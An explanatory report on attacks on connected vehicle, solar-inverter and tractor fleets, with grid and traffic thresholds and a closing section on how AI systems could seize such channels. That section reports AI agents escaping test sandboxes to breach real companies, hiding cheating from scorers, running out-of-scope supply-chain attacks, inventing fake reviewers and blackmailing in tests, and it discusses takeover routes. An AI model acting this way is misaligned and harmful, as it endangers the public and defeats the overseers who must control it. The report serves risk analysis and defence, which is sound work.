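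Owners' accounts are the easiest to steal but give access to the fewest machines. Thieves who target Li Auto accounts must steal another one for each car, which suits extortion but would be a poor way to stop a city's traffic. Web portals are a much better target because a single flaw can expose everyone, and such flaws are common. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University counted 413 security flaws in vehicles, according to Life.ru. Apps and online services accounted for 36.2% of them, compared with 23.5% for electronic components and firmware.

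An attacker could do the most damage through an update server, but that route may be harder than the management network because code signing can block a harmful file. Commands such as GM's slow-down request often lack a comparable check, so an attacker who only wants to stop machines may prefer to send an existing command.

An insider can make any of these attacks easier. The man in Austin no longer worked for the dealership, but he knew its system and a colleague's password. Viasat considered whether an insider had helped its attackers, and in 2023 it still did not know how they had obtained a working login, according to The Record. An employee who is allowed to approve a manufacturer's updates would not need to break in, but none of the known attacks involved such a person.

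### Has anyone turned an update channel against a fleet?

There is no public record of an outsider using a maker's update channel to disable a large fleet of vehicles, inverters or tractors. The intruder in Austin sent commands that the boxes in the cars were already built to carry out, and the Li Auto thieves use stolen accounts. The attackers in the Polish case installed harmful firmware, but separately at each site and mostly on controllers in substations. When Deye's inverters stopped in 2024, Deye itself was probably the cause.

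The Viasat attack comes closest to a counterexample, but the company's accounts of it differ. In March 2022, Viasat wrote that it had no evidence that the attackers had used its standard update processes. According to The Record's report of the 2023 talk, the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems, which let them send out a program that wiped the modems' memory. The CyberWire quotes a similar description of the server from *CSO*.

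Both accounts could be true if the attackers distributed their program from the update server and started it with management commands, without passing it off as a normal release. The later account is probably more reliable, because Viasat was still investigating when it published the earlier one. If the later account is right, outsiders have already used part of an update system to disable at least a third of a large network. The statement about vehicles, inverters and tractors would then still be true, but only because it doesn't cover modems.

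Attackers have also used the method successfully on ordinary computers. In June 2017, Russian military hackers broke into the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to spread the destructive software NotPetya. The attack crippled companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

Breaking into a vehicle maker's systems does not automatically give control of its vehicles. A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 halted production for about five weeks, but there is no public sign that it affected cars already on the road. The criminals may have been unable to reach the systems that communicate with the cars, or may not have tried because stopping the factories already gave them plenty of leverage.

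The lack of a known attack on a vehicle or inverter fleet is only modest evidence that such an attack would be difficult. Some failures, such as the one in Wuhan, still have no public explanation. A government with access to a foreign fleet would also have good reason not to use it in peacetime, because an attack would reveal the access and the maker would close it. The attackers who reached Viasat's modems disabled them on the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

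## How many machines would have to stop to cause a blackout or block a city?

The harm from stopping a fleet depends on what the machines are doing at the time. Stopping a million solar inverters at night would do little harm, and a combine harvester can stay locked all winter without its owner losing any grain. For Europe's electricity grid, the most commonly quoted danger level is a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. A loss that large would use up the grid's fast reserves but probably would not cause a blackout alone.

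### Why the grid has only seconds to react

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers are using at every moment. According to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, the system's frequency and voltage must stay within tight bands.

The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Conventional power stations use heavy rotating machines that turn in step. When one station fails, the machines in the others briefly replace the lost power with energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The machines' resistance to changes in speed is called inertia, and the more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency falls.

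Immediately after a loss, the frequency falls at this rate, in hertz per second:

f0 · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, and ΔP is the power suddenly lost. S is the combined capacity of the rotating machines. H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds they could supply their full output from their rotational energy alone. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for an Australian grid, with H and S multiplied into one figure for total inertia.

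In a system with 300 GW of rotating machines and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a loss of 3 GW would make the frequency fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 hertz per second. The 300 GW and the 4 seconds are assumptions, chosen to roughly match continental Europe.

| Sudden loss | Initial fall per second | Time to reach 49.0 Hz if nothing responded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 0.06 Hz | 16 seconds |
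| 5 GW | 0.10 Hz | 10 seconds |
| 10 GW | 0.21 Hz | 5 seconds |
| 30 GW | 0.6 Hz | 1.6 seconds |

In continental Europe, automatic load shedding begins when the grid's frequency falls to 49.0 hertz. Relays then cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. If the frequency still fell to 47.5 hertz, inverters would have to disconnect as well, which would make the shortage worse. In the Australian state that Hui and colleagues studied, load shedding begins at 48.75 hertz and has five stages, each of which disconnects 15% of consumption.

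Most solar inverters add no inertia. If only 150 GW of rotating machines were running on a sunny day, a loss of 3 GW would lower the frequency twice as fast as in the table.

### What the reserves cover

Operators on the continental grid keep about 3 GW of fast reserve, enough to replace its two largest generating units if both fail at once. Hui and colleagues cite a study that uses 4.5 GW, a figure that may include reserves outside that grid. The reserve must start responding within 2 seconds and may take up to 30 seconds to deliver in full, according to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2025).

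A loss of 30 GW would therefore reach the load-shedding threshold before the reserve had to start. A loss of 3 GW would leave time for much of the reserve to act, though how much depends on the type of plant. Hui and colleagues model a reserve plant's output as Pmax · (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where Pmax is the most it can add, t is the time since the loss and τ is its speed factor. A plant delivers about 63% of its reserve after τ seconds. In the Australian data, acceptable speed factors range from 0.2 to 15 seconds, and batteries are among the fastest.

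Europe's grid has already had a sudden loss of close to 3 GW. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped simultaneously and took 2.66 GW off the grid, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to DNV's study for SolarPower Europe. At the formula's initial rate, the frequency would have fallen that far in about two seconds, so something must have slowed the fall almost immediately.

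A grid can also withstand a larger shortage without collapsing completely. In November 2006, a badly coordinated line disconnection in northern Germany split the continental grid into three parts, leaving the western part short of about 9 GW. Load shedding cut off about 15 million households, but the grid kept running and operators restored supply within about two hours.

The same loss of power disturbs a small grid much more than a large one. In March 2021, a fast-moving bank of cloud cut rooftop solar output in Western Australia by about 300 MW within a few minutes. According to Hui and colleagues, the frequency there dropped to 49.5 hertz, a far bigger fall than when France lost nearly nine times as much power.

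### Where the 3 GW figure comes from

The executive summary of DNV's study says that, according to power system simulations, a targeted compromise of 3 GW "can have significant implications for Europe's power grid". DNV first used the European grid operators' planning model for 2030 to test how a sudden change in solar output would affect power lines and voltages in one region. It then used the operators' 2024 dynamic model to compare a local loss of solar power with a more widespread one, including how fast and how far the frequency fell. The detailed assumptions and results are in a confidential appendix.

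The public chapter on the simulations is less alarming than the summary. It describes the European grid as "quite resilient" to sudden losses and cites the French case as confirmation. It also says that some scenarios could set off a cascade, in which one disconnection causes the next, with voltage as the main concern.

DNV says it chose 3 GW because this is the size of Europe's control reserve. It estimates that a loss of 10 GW would most likely trigger a cascading outage, but says this figure needs further research. In its threat scoring, DNV rates a sudden disruption of 3 to 10 GW as "moderate". The 3 GW threshold is therefore best understood as the point at which the reserve runs out. Outsiders cannot check whether a loss of 3 GW caused a blackout in any of DNV's simulations.

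### How many makers could reach 3 GW?

DNV says that over a dozen makers, Western and non-Western, each control significantly more than 3 GW. Nobody publishes how much of each brand is in use, so DNV starts from shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023 and assumes that each maker can reach 70% of the inverters it shipped. It counts seven makers above 10 GW and 13 above 5 GW. The rounded shipments in its chart give six and 12, which hardly affects the argument.

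A bigger problem is that DNV counts capacity, but the grid would lose only what the inverters were producing at the time. Makers also usually have no direct access to large plants, which account for 35% of Europe's solar capacity. The last column below is therefore 65% of each maker's shipments, multiplied by an assumed 70% online share, then halved because panels across a continent rarely all run at full power at once.

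| Maker | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 | Within reach, on DNV's assumption | Output from small plants online, at half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 114 GW | 80 GW | 26 GW |
| Sungrow (China) | 54 GW | 38 GW | 12 GW |
| SMA (Germany) | 30 GW | 21 GW | 7 GW |
| SolarEdge (Israel) | 25 GW | 18 GW | 6 GW |
| GoodWe (China) | 17 GW | 12 GW | 4 GW |
| Fronius (Austria) | 17 GW | 12 GW | 4 GW |
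| Growatt (China) | 13 GW | 9 GW | Just under 3 GW |

On this stricter count, six makers could still remove more than 3 GW, and three of them are Chinese. The column is only a rough guide, because some makers sell mostly to homes and others mostly to large plants. It also leaves out harmful firmware, which could reach large plants too. A platform such as Solarman, which manages inverters of many brands, could give one intruder access to several makers' equipment.

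Chinese brands account for about 226 of the 350 GW shipped, or 65%. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade body for European manufacturers, says about 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity uses Chinese inverters. With inverters running at half power, 3 GW of output comes from 6 GW of installed inverters, or 3% of that 200 GW.

The number of machines depends on their size. *NCCS Gap Analysis* (2025), a SolarDefend consultant's slides for a European committee on grid cybersecurity, reports more than 10 million solar installations, with over 75 GW of capacity in homes. If nearly all the installations are in homes, the average home system has a capacity of about 7.5 kW. Removing 6 GW would then mean stopping about 800,000 home systems, or 120 solar farms of 50 MW each.

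Both industry bodies have an interest in how governments respond to these figures. SolarPower Europe commissioned the DNV study, and its board adopted it. The European Inverter Forum, an industry group, supplied technical input. The association's concerns, according to the SolarDefend slides, include costly retrofits and distrust of the industry, so it has reason to prefer security rules to a ban that would require owners to replace equipment. The manufacturing council's members would sell more if governments restricted their Chinese competitors. The council's 200 GW figure is still plausible because it is close to what the shipment data show.

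### Why night is only a partial answer

Hui and colleagues take seriously the objection that the grid could manage without hacked inverters, since it manages without solar power every night. Conventional power stations can replace solar power, and an attacker who controlled only solar inverters could do very little after dark or on a dull winter day.

But solar output falls over hours at dusk, and operators know when to expect it, so they start other power stations in advance. At midday many of those stations are off or running at low output, and they may be too slow to replace solar power that disappears in a second.

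In the Australian state that Hui and colleagues studied, rooftop solar supplied up to about 75% of consumption at noon, when inertia was also at its lowest. At times, the reserves available to make up for lost generation came to only 10–15% of rooftop solar output. Operators had sized them for the failure of a large generator, a risk that does not rise with solar output. They could reduce the shortfall by buying more reserve on sunny days. Asked whether hacked inverters threaten the grid, the researchers answer "yes-and-no", because they expect a serious effect only from a carefully planned attack.

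Switching inverters off and on repeatedly could be worse than tripping them once. A failed power station normally stays off, so the reserves have to replace its output only once. With repeated switching, the reserves would have to respond to a shortage each time the inverters went off and a surplus each time they came back on.

DNV worries more about reactive power, which inverters can supply or absorb. If many inverters suddenly changed how much they supply or absorb, the voltage could swing far enough for protective equipment to disconnect other nearby generators. DNV does not know how well existing controls would counteract this and says a large-scale physical test is not feasible. The danger is plausible, but DNV gives no public figure for how many inverters it would take.

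### What the Iberian blackout adds

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control and a cascade of disconnecting generators, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Spain's grid operator had ruled out a cyberattack early on, as FAU noted in May 2025.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence. Plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. The total loss of about 2 GW in 20 seconds was less than France had lost in 2023 and well within the European reserve.

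The problem in Spain was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise voltage, and generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power. A generator that disconnects because of high voltage stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects.

Several weaknesses let this happen. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so Spanish generators had little margin before their protection disconnected them. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power and so did not respond to the voltage. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support expected of them. Spain also had coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

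Load shedding, which disconnects customers to protect a grid that is short of power, started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. The voltage was already too high, and disconnecting customers did not lower it because that left the lines carrying even less power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25.6 GW of consumption and Portugal 5.9 GW, and that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Elsewhere in Europe, only a small area of southern France was affected, and only briefly.

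Home inverters played a part even though no one had tampered with them. One inverter company reported that small units, such as those on houses, had tripped as the voltage rose. Homes that had been producing their own electricity then drew it from the grid, which reduced the load on some transmission lines and raised the voltage again.

*How China could crash Europe's energy grid*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, draws a stronger conclusion from the blackout. It puts the loss at 2.2 GW and argues, without citing a simulation or past case, that outages of only a few hundred megawatts could cause blackouts across Europe. A few hundred megawatts might be enough on a weak part of the grid already close to its voltage limit, as Spain's was, but the French loss shows that a much larger failure elsewhere can pass almost unnoticed.

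The Reynolds Center's *As Europe welcomes Chinese solar, some see a Trojan horse* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack, drawn from experts' reports and interviews, that resembles the blackout. At midday, hackers disconnect tens of thousands of small rooftop installations, and the grid loses more than 5 GW. A loss that large could plausibly be dangerous, since it exceeds the reserve by 2 GW. But the number of installations seems too low. Even if there were 100,000, each would have to be producing 50 kilowatts, as much as a large commercial roof. If they were on ordinary homes, the attacker would need to disconnect well over half a million.

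So the number of gigawatts lost is, on its own, a poor guide to whether a blackout would follow. An attack that also exploited voltage problems might need less than 3 GW, but the grid would already have to be vulnerable. Many of these weaknesses can be fixed. Agora Energiewende points out that inverters can help to stabilise a grid, but that rules requiring them to do so are missing.

### What independent simulations found

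Since the Polish attacks of December 2025, researchers have published simulations with checkable figures. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) simulates disconnecting solar plants from a standard test grid. When one 190 MW plant fails, the frequency hardly changes. When six plants totalling 1,115 MW fail at once, the remaining generators fall out of step with one another about a second later. Losing all nine plants, or 1,500 MW, leads to a rapid collapse.

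A related study, *Resilience Revisited* (2026), gives the test grid's total capacity as 10,610 MW. The grid absorbed a loss of 1.8% of that capacity and failed at 10.5%. Those shares would be about 5 GW and 32 GW on a 300 GW system. This scaling is crude because the test grid has only ten conventional generators, while Europe has thousands. The result is consistent with the view that Europe could absorb a loss of 3 GW but not 30 GW, though the breaking point could be almost anywhere in between.

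*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) modelled voltage on the grid of Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island. The researchers found 571 vulnerable solar devices on the island that were exposed to the internet, and simulated the worst an attacker could do with them. Manipulating 41.1 MW pushed the voltage more than 10% below normal at 18 of the model's 37 nodes and overloaded 6 of its 89 lines. On a real grid, this could damage motors and transformers, or make protective equipment cut off customers.

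Oahu's demand peaks at a little over 1,000 MW, so 41.1 MW is around 4% of it. This supports DNV's concern about voltage, because losing 4% of supply would be much milder than the simulated attack. However, the result is an upper limit. The attacker in the model chooses the most harmful settings for every inverter, and the grid is a synthetic one on a small island with no connections to other grids, so it would be wrong to apply the 4% figure to Europe.

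### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan?

A stopped car blocks part of a road, whereas a stopped inverter reduces a shared supply of power. The number of stopped cars per kilometre therefore matters more than the total. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated many cars stopping at the same moment.

The researchers simulated a three-lane road on which drivers kept their distance and changed lanes as real ones do, then stopped some of the cars at random. The simulations covered every share of stopped cars from none to all, and traffic ceased completely in about 85% of them. The outcome depended on whether stopped cars happened to stand side by side across all the lanes, leaving no gap for others to pass.

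The chance of this is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) · (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L·ρ)^ℓ)

where L is the length of the road, ℓ the number of lanes and ρ the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The letter s is the distance within which two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes leave no room to pass between them, which the researchers set at 14 metres. On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs. Each pair has about a 2.8% chance of being close enough to block the road, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 64%. Six cars per lane is less than 5% of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

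Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. At 20, almost every road was blocked. Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is roughly 10% of what the streets can hold, or 30% of the vehicles on them in moderate traffic.

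Fewer stopped cars could still block a neighbourhood. When the researchers simulated 2,500 stopped cars spread at random over Manhattan, more than 95% of streets stayed open, but in one run the cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The stalled Waymos in San Francisco were a milder case of this kind of local disruption.

The four largest carmakers each accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that if one of them were hacked at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be above 40%, and if two were hacked, above 95%. They also found that if the city's connected cars were divided among 20 separate networks, the chance of citywide disruption from a break-in to one network would be below 10%.

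These odds assume that an attacker could stop every car of a given make, which was unrealistic in 2019. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) estimates that 20% of American vehicles could connect to the internet. If that share applied to each make, a company with 10% of the cars could have reached only 2% of all traffic. The assumption becomes more realistic every year as connected cars replace older ones, but a stop command would still have to work on many different models.

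The model also places stopped cars at random, whereas real traffic bunches at traffic lights and on main roads. It leaves out junctions, although the researchers calculate that this makes little difference. The formula performed well when they tested it against recorded positions of real cars, but the recordings contained no mass stoppage. No city has ever had a stoppage on this scale, and New York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous accidents.

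The citywide calculation also does not show how long the blockage would last. Drivers could push some cars aside, and police could open a lane for ambulances. Tow trucks would clear the rest, but they would have to get through the blocked streets first.

### Why the date matters more for tractors

Locking a tractor threatens farm work that has to be finished within a certain time, not a city's power supply or traffic. Rain, wind or sprouting spoils ripe grain that is left in the field too long, and late sowing can reduce the next crop. For the rest of the year, most of these machines are needed much less urgently.

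A hypothetical farm has 500 hectares of wheat, one combine harvester that can cut 30 hectares a day, and 20 dry days before the crop starts to spoil. The harvest takes about 17 days, which leaves three to spare. A lock that stops the machine for a week would not affect the harvest in January, but during those 20 days it would leave only 13 for cutting. That is enough for 390 hectares, so the other 110, or 22% of the crop, would stay in the field.

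If a few thousand harvesters stopped during harvest, they could do more harm than if many more tractors stopped in winter. Harvest dates differ by crop and region, so many machines would be idle during an attack on a whole country at once. Farmers can often borrow a harvester or hire a contractor, but this becomes much harder if every machine of the same brand has stopped and the neighbours need theirs too.

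The damage would also take longer to reach the public than a blackout would, because stored grain and imports would cover part of the loss. Prices might rise before there were any shortages. Farmers who missed a harvest could still lose a year's income.

Without more data, nobody can give a threshold for farms comparable to the 3 GW for the grid or the 13 cars per kilometre for Manhattan. An estimate would require the number of connected harvesters of each brand working in each region, and how many of those would obey a stop command. It would also require the usual number of dry harvest days, the spare capacity among neighbours and contractors, and the time a dealer needs to unlock a machine. Weather records could supply the dry days, but the other figures would have to come mainly from manufacturers, dealers and contractors.

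## How could an AI system gain control of such a channel, and what would it gain?

There is no public record of an AI system taking control of a fleet of vehicles, inverters or tractors. But in autumn 2026, AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including Deere. An agent could reach a maker's remote channel by breaking in from outside, by abusing a role in the maker's software work, or by persuading or pressuring staff. It might also already have access because it runs the fleet.

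None of these routes requires the AI to have hostile aims. In its safety plans for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might take unauthorised action without a human attacker.

| Route | If a human attacker directs or hijacks the AI | If the AI is misaligned |
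|---|---|---|
| Breaking in from outside | The attacker names the target and the AI does the work | The AI picks the target itself |
| Working on the maker's software | The attacker must first hijack the maker's AI | The AI abuses permissions it already has |
| Persuading or pressuring staff | The AI writes the messages or imitates a colleague's voice | The AI deceives staff to get something it needs |
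| Running the fleet | The attacker takes over the AI or feeds it false information | The AI sends the harmful commands itself |

Misalignment matters most in an AI that a manufacturer already trusts, because that AI starts with access that a human attacker would have to work to get.

### Breaking in from outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has models attack simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 tests of a model from the American company Anthropic. A full takeover of the main test network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

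A second network, Cooling Tower, is built around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since each version made only ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

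An attacker who wants to stop a fleet may need little skill with industrial equipment. A manufacturer's back end is mostly ordinary computing, and the manufacturer's own software carries out requests, such as GM's slow-down command, on the machine. Tests on office networks are therefore at least as relevant to cars and inverters as tests on industrial networks.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a much harder test, published in December. AISI's Zero Energy network had security software on its computers, a dedicated workstation for administrators and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

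AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. An AI company can't block someone who misuses a downloaded model on their own computers, as it can a customer who misuses its service.

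The security company Irregular tests AI models on current commercial software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category. Such a model may still be unable to break into update servers that are as well protected as the targets in that category, but the flaws that researchers found at Kia and Subaru were in ordinary web portals.

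A human hacker directed the agents that broke into Deere's website. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes how Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the campaign through an AI platform that the hacker had left exposed. The hacker gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and typically took about 23 hours to break in when they succeeded. Fagerland put the total cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per success.

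Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by one of its suppliers. The report does not mention any machines. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so the campaign found the weakest companies in a large group. Someone who needed to break into one particular carmaker would have worse odds, though they could spend far more than $50.

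Switzerland has since confirmed five cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Of the four routes, a break-in directed by a human is the most immediate concern because it already works against real companies.

AI agents have also broken into companies without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, a commentary based on OpenAI's account and press reports, says OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet, collected exposed passwords and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems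 between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood investigated and found that some agents had disguised their cheating to fool the program that scored the test, rather than people. The agents were apparently trying to get a better test result and had no wider plan against humans. This is still a mild form of misalignment, and it was enough to cause a real break-in. The same could happen at a carmaker if the back end got in the way of an agent with a narrow task.

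Other tests went wrong in similar ways that summer. OpenAI's models hacked a real website during an evaluation by Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after someone left a test environment connected to the internet.

### Working on the maker's software

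An AI that helps write a carmaker's software could get its own code into the cars without breaking in. It would propose a change, a reviewer would approve it, and the carmaker would sign the finished software and send it to the fleet. Every car would accept the update because the signature would be genuine.

The AI's chance of success depends heavily on how people respond when they catch a harmful change. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of them. If the first one caught leads to an investigation, an AI that tries once has a 5% chance of success. But harmful code often looks like an ordinary mistake, and if the reviewer only sends each change back for correction, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A copy of the AI that wrote the code may not help much as a reviewer, since both may have the same flaw.

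The best evidence that a model might do this unasked comes from AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that others will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, on targets outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The tests ran in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

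AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A maker that automates its approvals could have the same problem.

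OpenAI got very different results when it gave models difficult or impossible tasks in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. These results do not contradict AISI's, because the tests set different tasks and counted different things. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that Astra is safe, while AISI acknowledges that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. Neither test had a model work on vehicle or inverter software, so neither shows how likely a model would be to exceed its permitted targets at a carmaker.

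In tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, its model Mythos 5 carried out a supply-chain attack that reached real computers. It published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). No report connects any of these systems to a maker of vehicles, inverters or tractors. But these makers build their products partly from public software, and if a harmful package got into a build unnoticed, the maker would sign it along with everything else.

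A human attacker could instead tamper with the AI that a maker uses. In 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training text. About 250 planted documents were enough to make the models they tested produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. Getting a model to write subtly harmful firmware would presumably be harder, but a maker could not easily inspect the training data of a model it had bought.

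The companies say much more about AI in their products than about how their software departments use it. Their engineers very probably use AI coding assistants, as software developers elsewhere do. A buyer would need to know whether an AI is allowed to approve a change, start a release or request a signature, but the companies rarely publish this.

### Persuading or pressuring staff

AI agents have already tried to deceive real software developers. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and gave them live internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet across 10 of the runs. Some created fake identities to get malicious code approved.

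In one case, according to the programmer Simon Willison, an agent submitted harmful code to a public project and a second false identity claimed to have reviewed it. He found the incident "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the hacking filters. Mythos 5 took most of the actions. OpenAI attributes two to GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI is uncertain how far the model knew it was dealing with real people.

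These points make the incident less alarming as evidence of bad intent, but they are less reassuring about the method, because the agents invented a reviewer without anyone suggesting it. A human or a misaligned AI that wanted to get code into a carmaker's software could use the same deception, and the people reviewing the code could not easily tell which was behind it.

Evidence that an AI might pressure people comes mainly from an artificial test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so nearly as often. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no real case of such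 blackmail. Newer models may behave better or be better at recognising a test.

Criminals already use AI to impersonate managers. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. No misaligned AI was involved. The employee had authority to move the money, and someone at a vehicle maker with authority to release an update would be a comparable target. Requiring two people to approve a release makes the deception harder, especially if they check with each other in person.

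### Running the fleet already

Some makers already let software operate machines with little human involvement. Deere announced an autonomous version of its 8R tractor in 2022 and has sold self-driving technology since. A farmer starts the tractor from a phone app, and a neural network uses camera images to determine whether the tractor should keep moving. Tesla's Autobidder software determines when large grid batteries should charge or sell power. Enphase, an American inverter maker, advertises AI that plans home battery charging around changing electricity prices.

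Most of these systems do one job. The model that drives a robotaxi, for example, processes data about the road around one car and does not plan for the rest of the fleet. A misaligned AI would be more dangerous as a general-purpose agent that dispatches vehicles, diagnoses faults and schedules updates, because it would already have access to the whole fleet and a legitimate reason to use that access.

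Companies may give an AI such access gradually. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, it said that Grok could not give commands to the car. By December, an update let Grok set navigation destinations. This is fairly harmless while a person is driving, but it would let Grok control where a driverless car goes.

No AI is known to have used a fleet it was running against the fleet's owners. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan were apparently accidents. A human attacker might be able to misuse a fleet without changing the AI that runs it, by sending false information such as a fake outage alert to Waymo's cars.

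### What would control of a fleet be worth?

An attacker can stop the machines, threaten to stop them or put them to work. Stopping them is easiest because many machines already accept a command that does this. Stopping them could block roads, delay repair crews or distract a government while something else happened. The attacker would benefit less as people cleared the roads and recovered the machines.

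A threat could last longer, because the attacker keeps access. But the attacker has to prove the threat is real, perhaps by stopping a few machines, and the maker would then look for how the attacker got in. The Li Auto thieves could ignore this problem because they dealt with individual owners, who had little choice but to pay or wait. A government could order a maker to disconnect its servers, so a threat against a country would be much stronger from someone who had access to several makers' systems and could still use the others.

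A government would also have to believe that giving in would end the threat. A criminal gang may want to be known for keeping its word, so that later victims pay. A misaligned AI that has just revealed itself would struggle to make a credible promise, because people would expect it to keep its access and use it again.

Using the machines requires much more control than stopping them. Ruter found that Yutong could in theory stop its bus, but did not find that Yutong could drive it. Waymo's fleet of more than 2,500 cars can drive without anyone inside, but Tesla alone has sold nearly a thousand times as many cars in the United States, and most of them still need a driver. An AI could therefore stop far more vehicles today than it could use. This gap will narrow as makers sell more machines that can work alone.

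Even a driverless truck needs people to load it, charge it and replace its tyres, so an AI that wanted to build or defend something would need human helpers or capable robots as well as vehicles. Large batteries are an exception, because they can supply power on command without anyone on site.

### How do takeover arguments use infrastructure?

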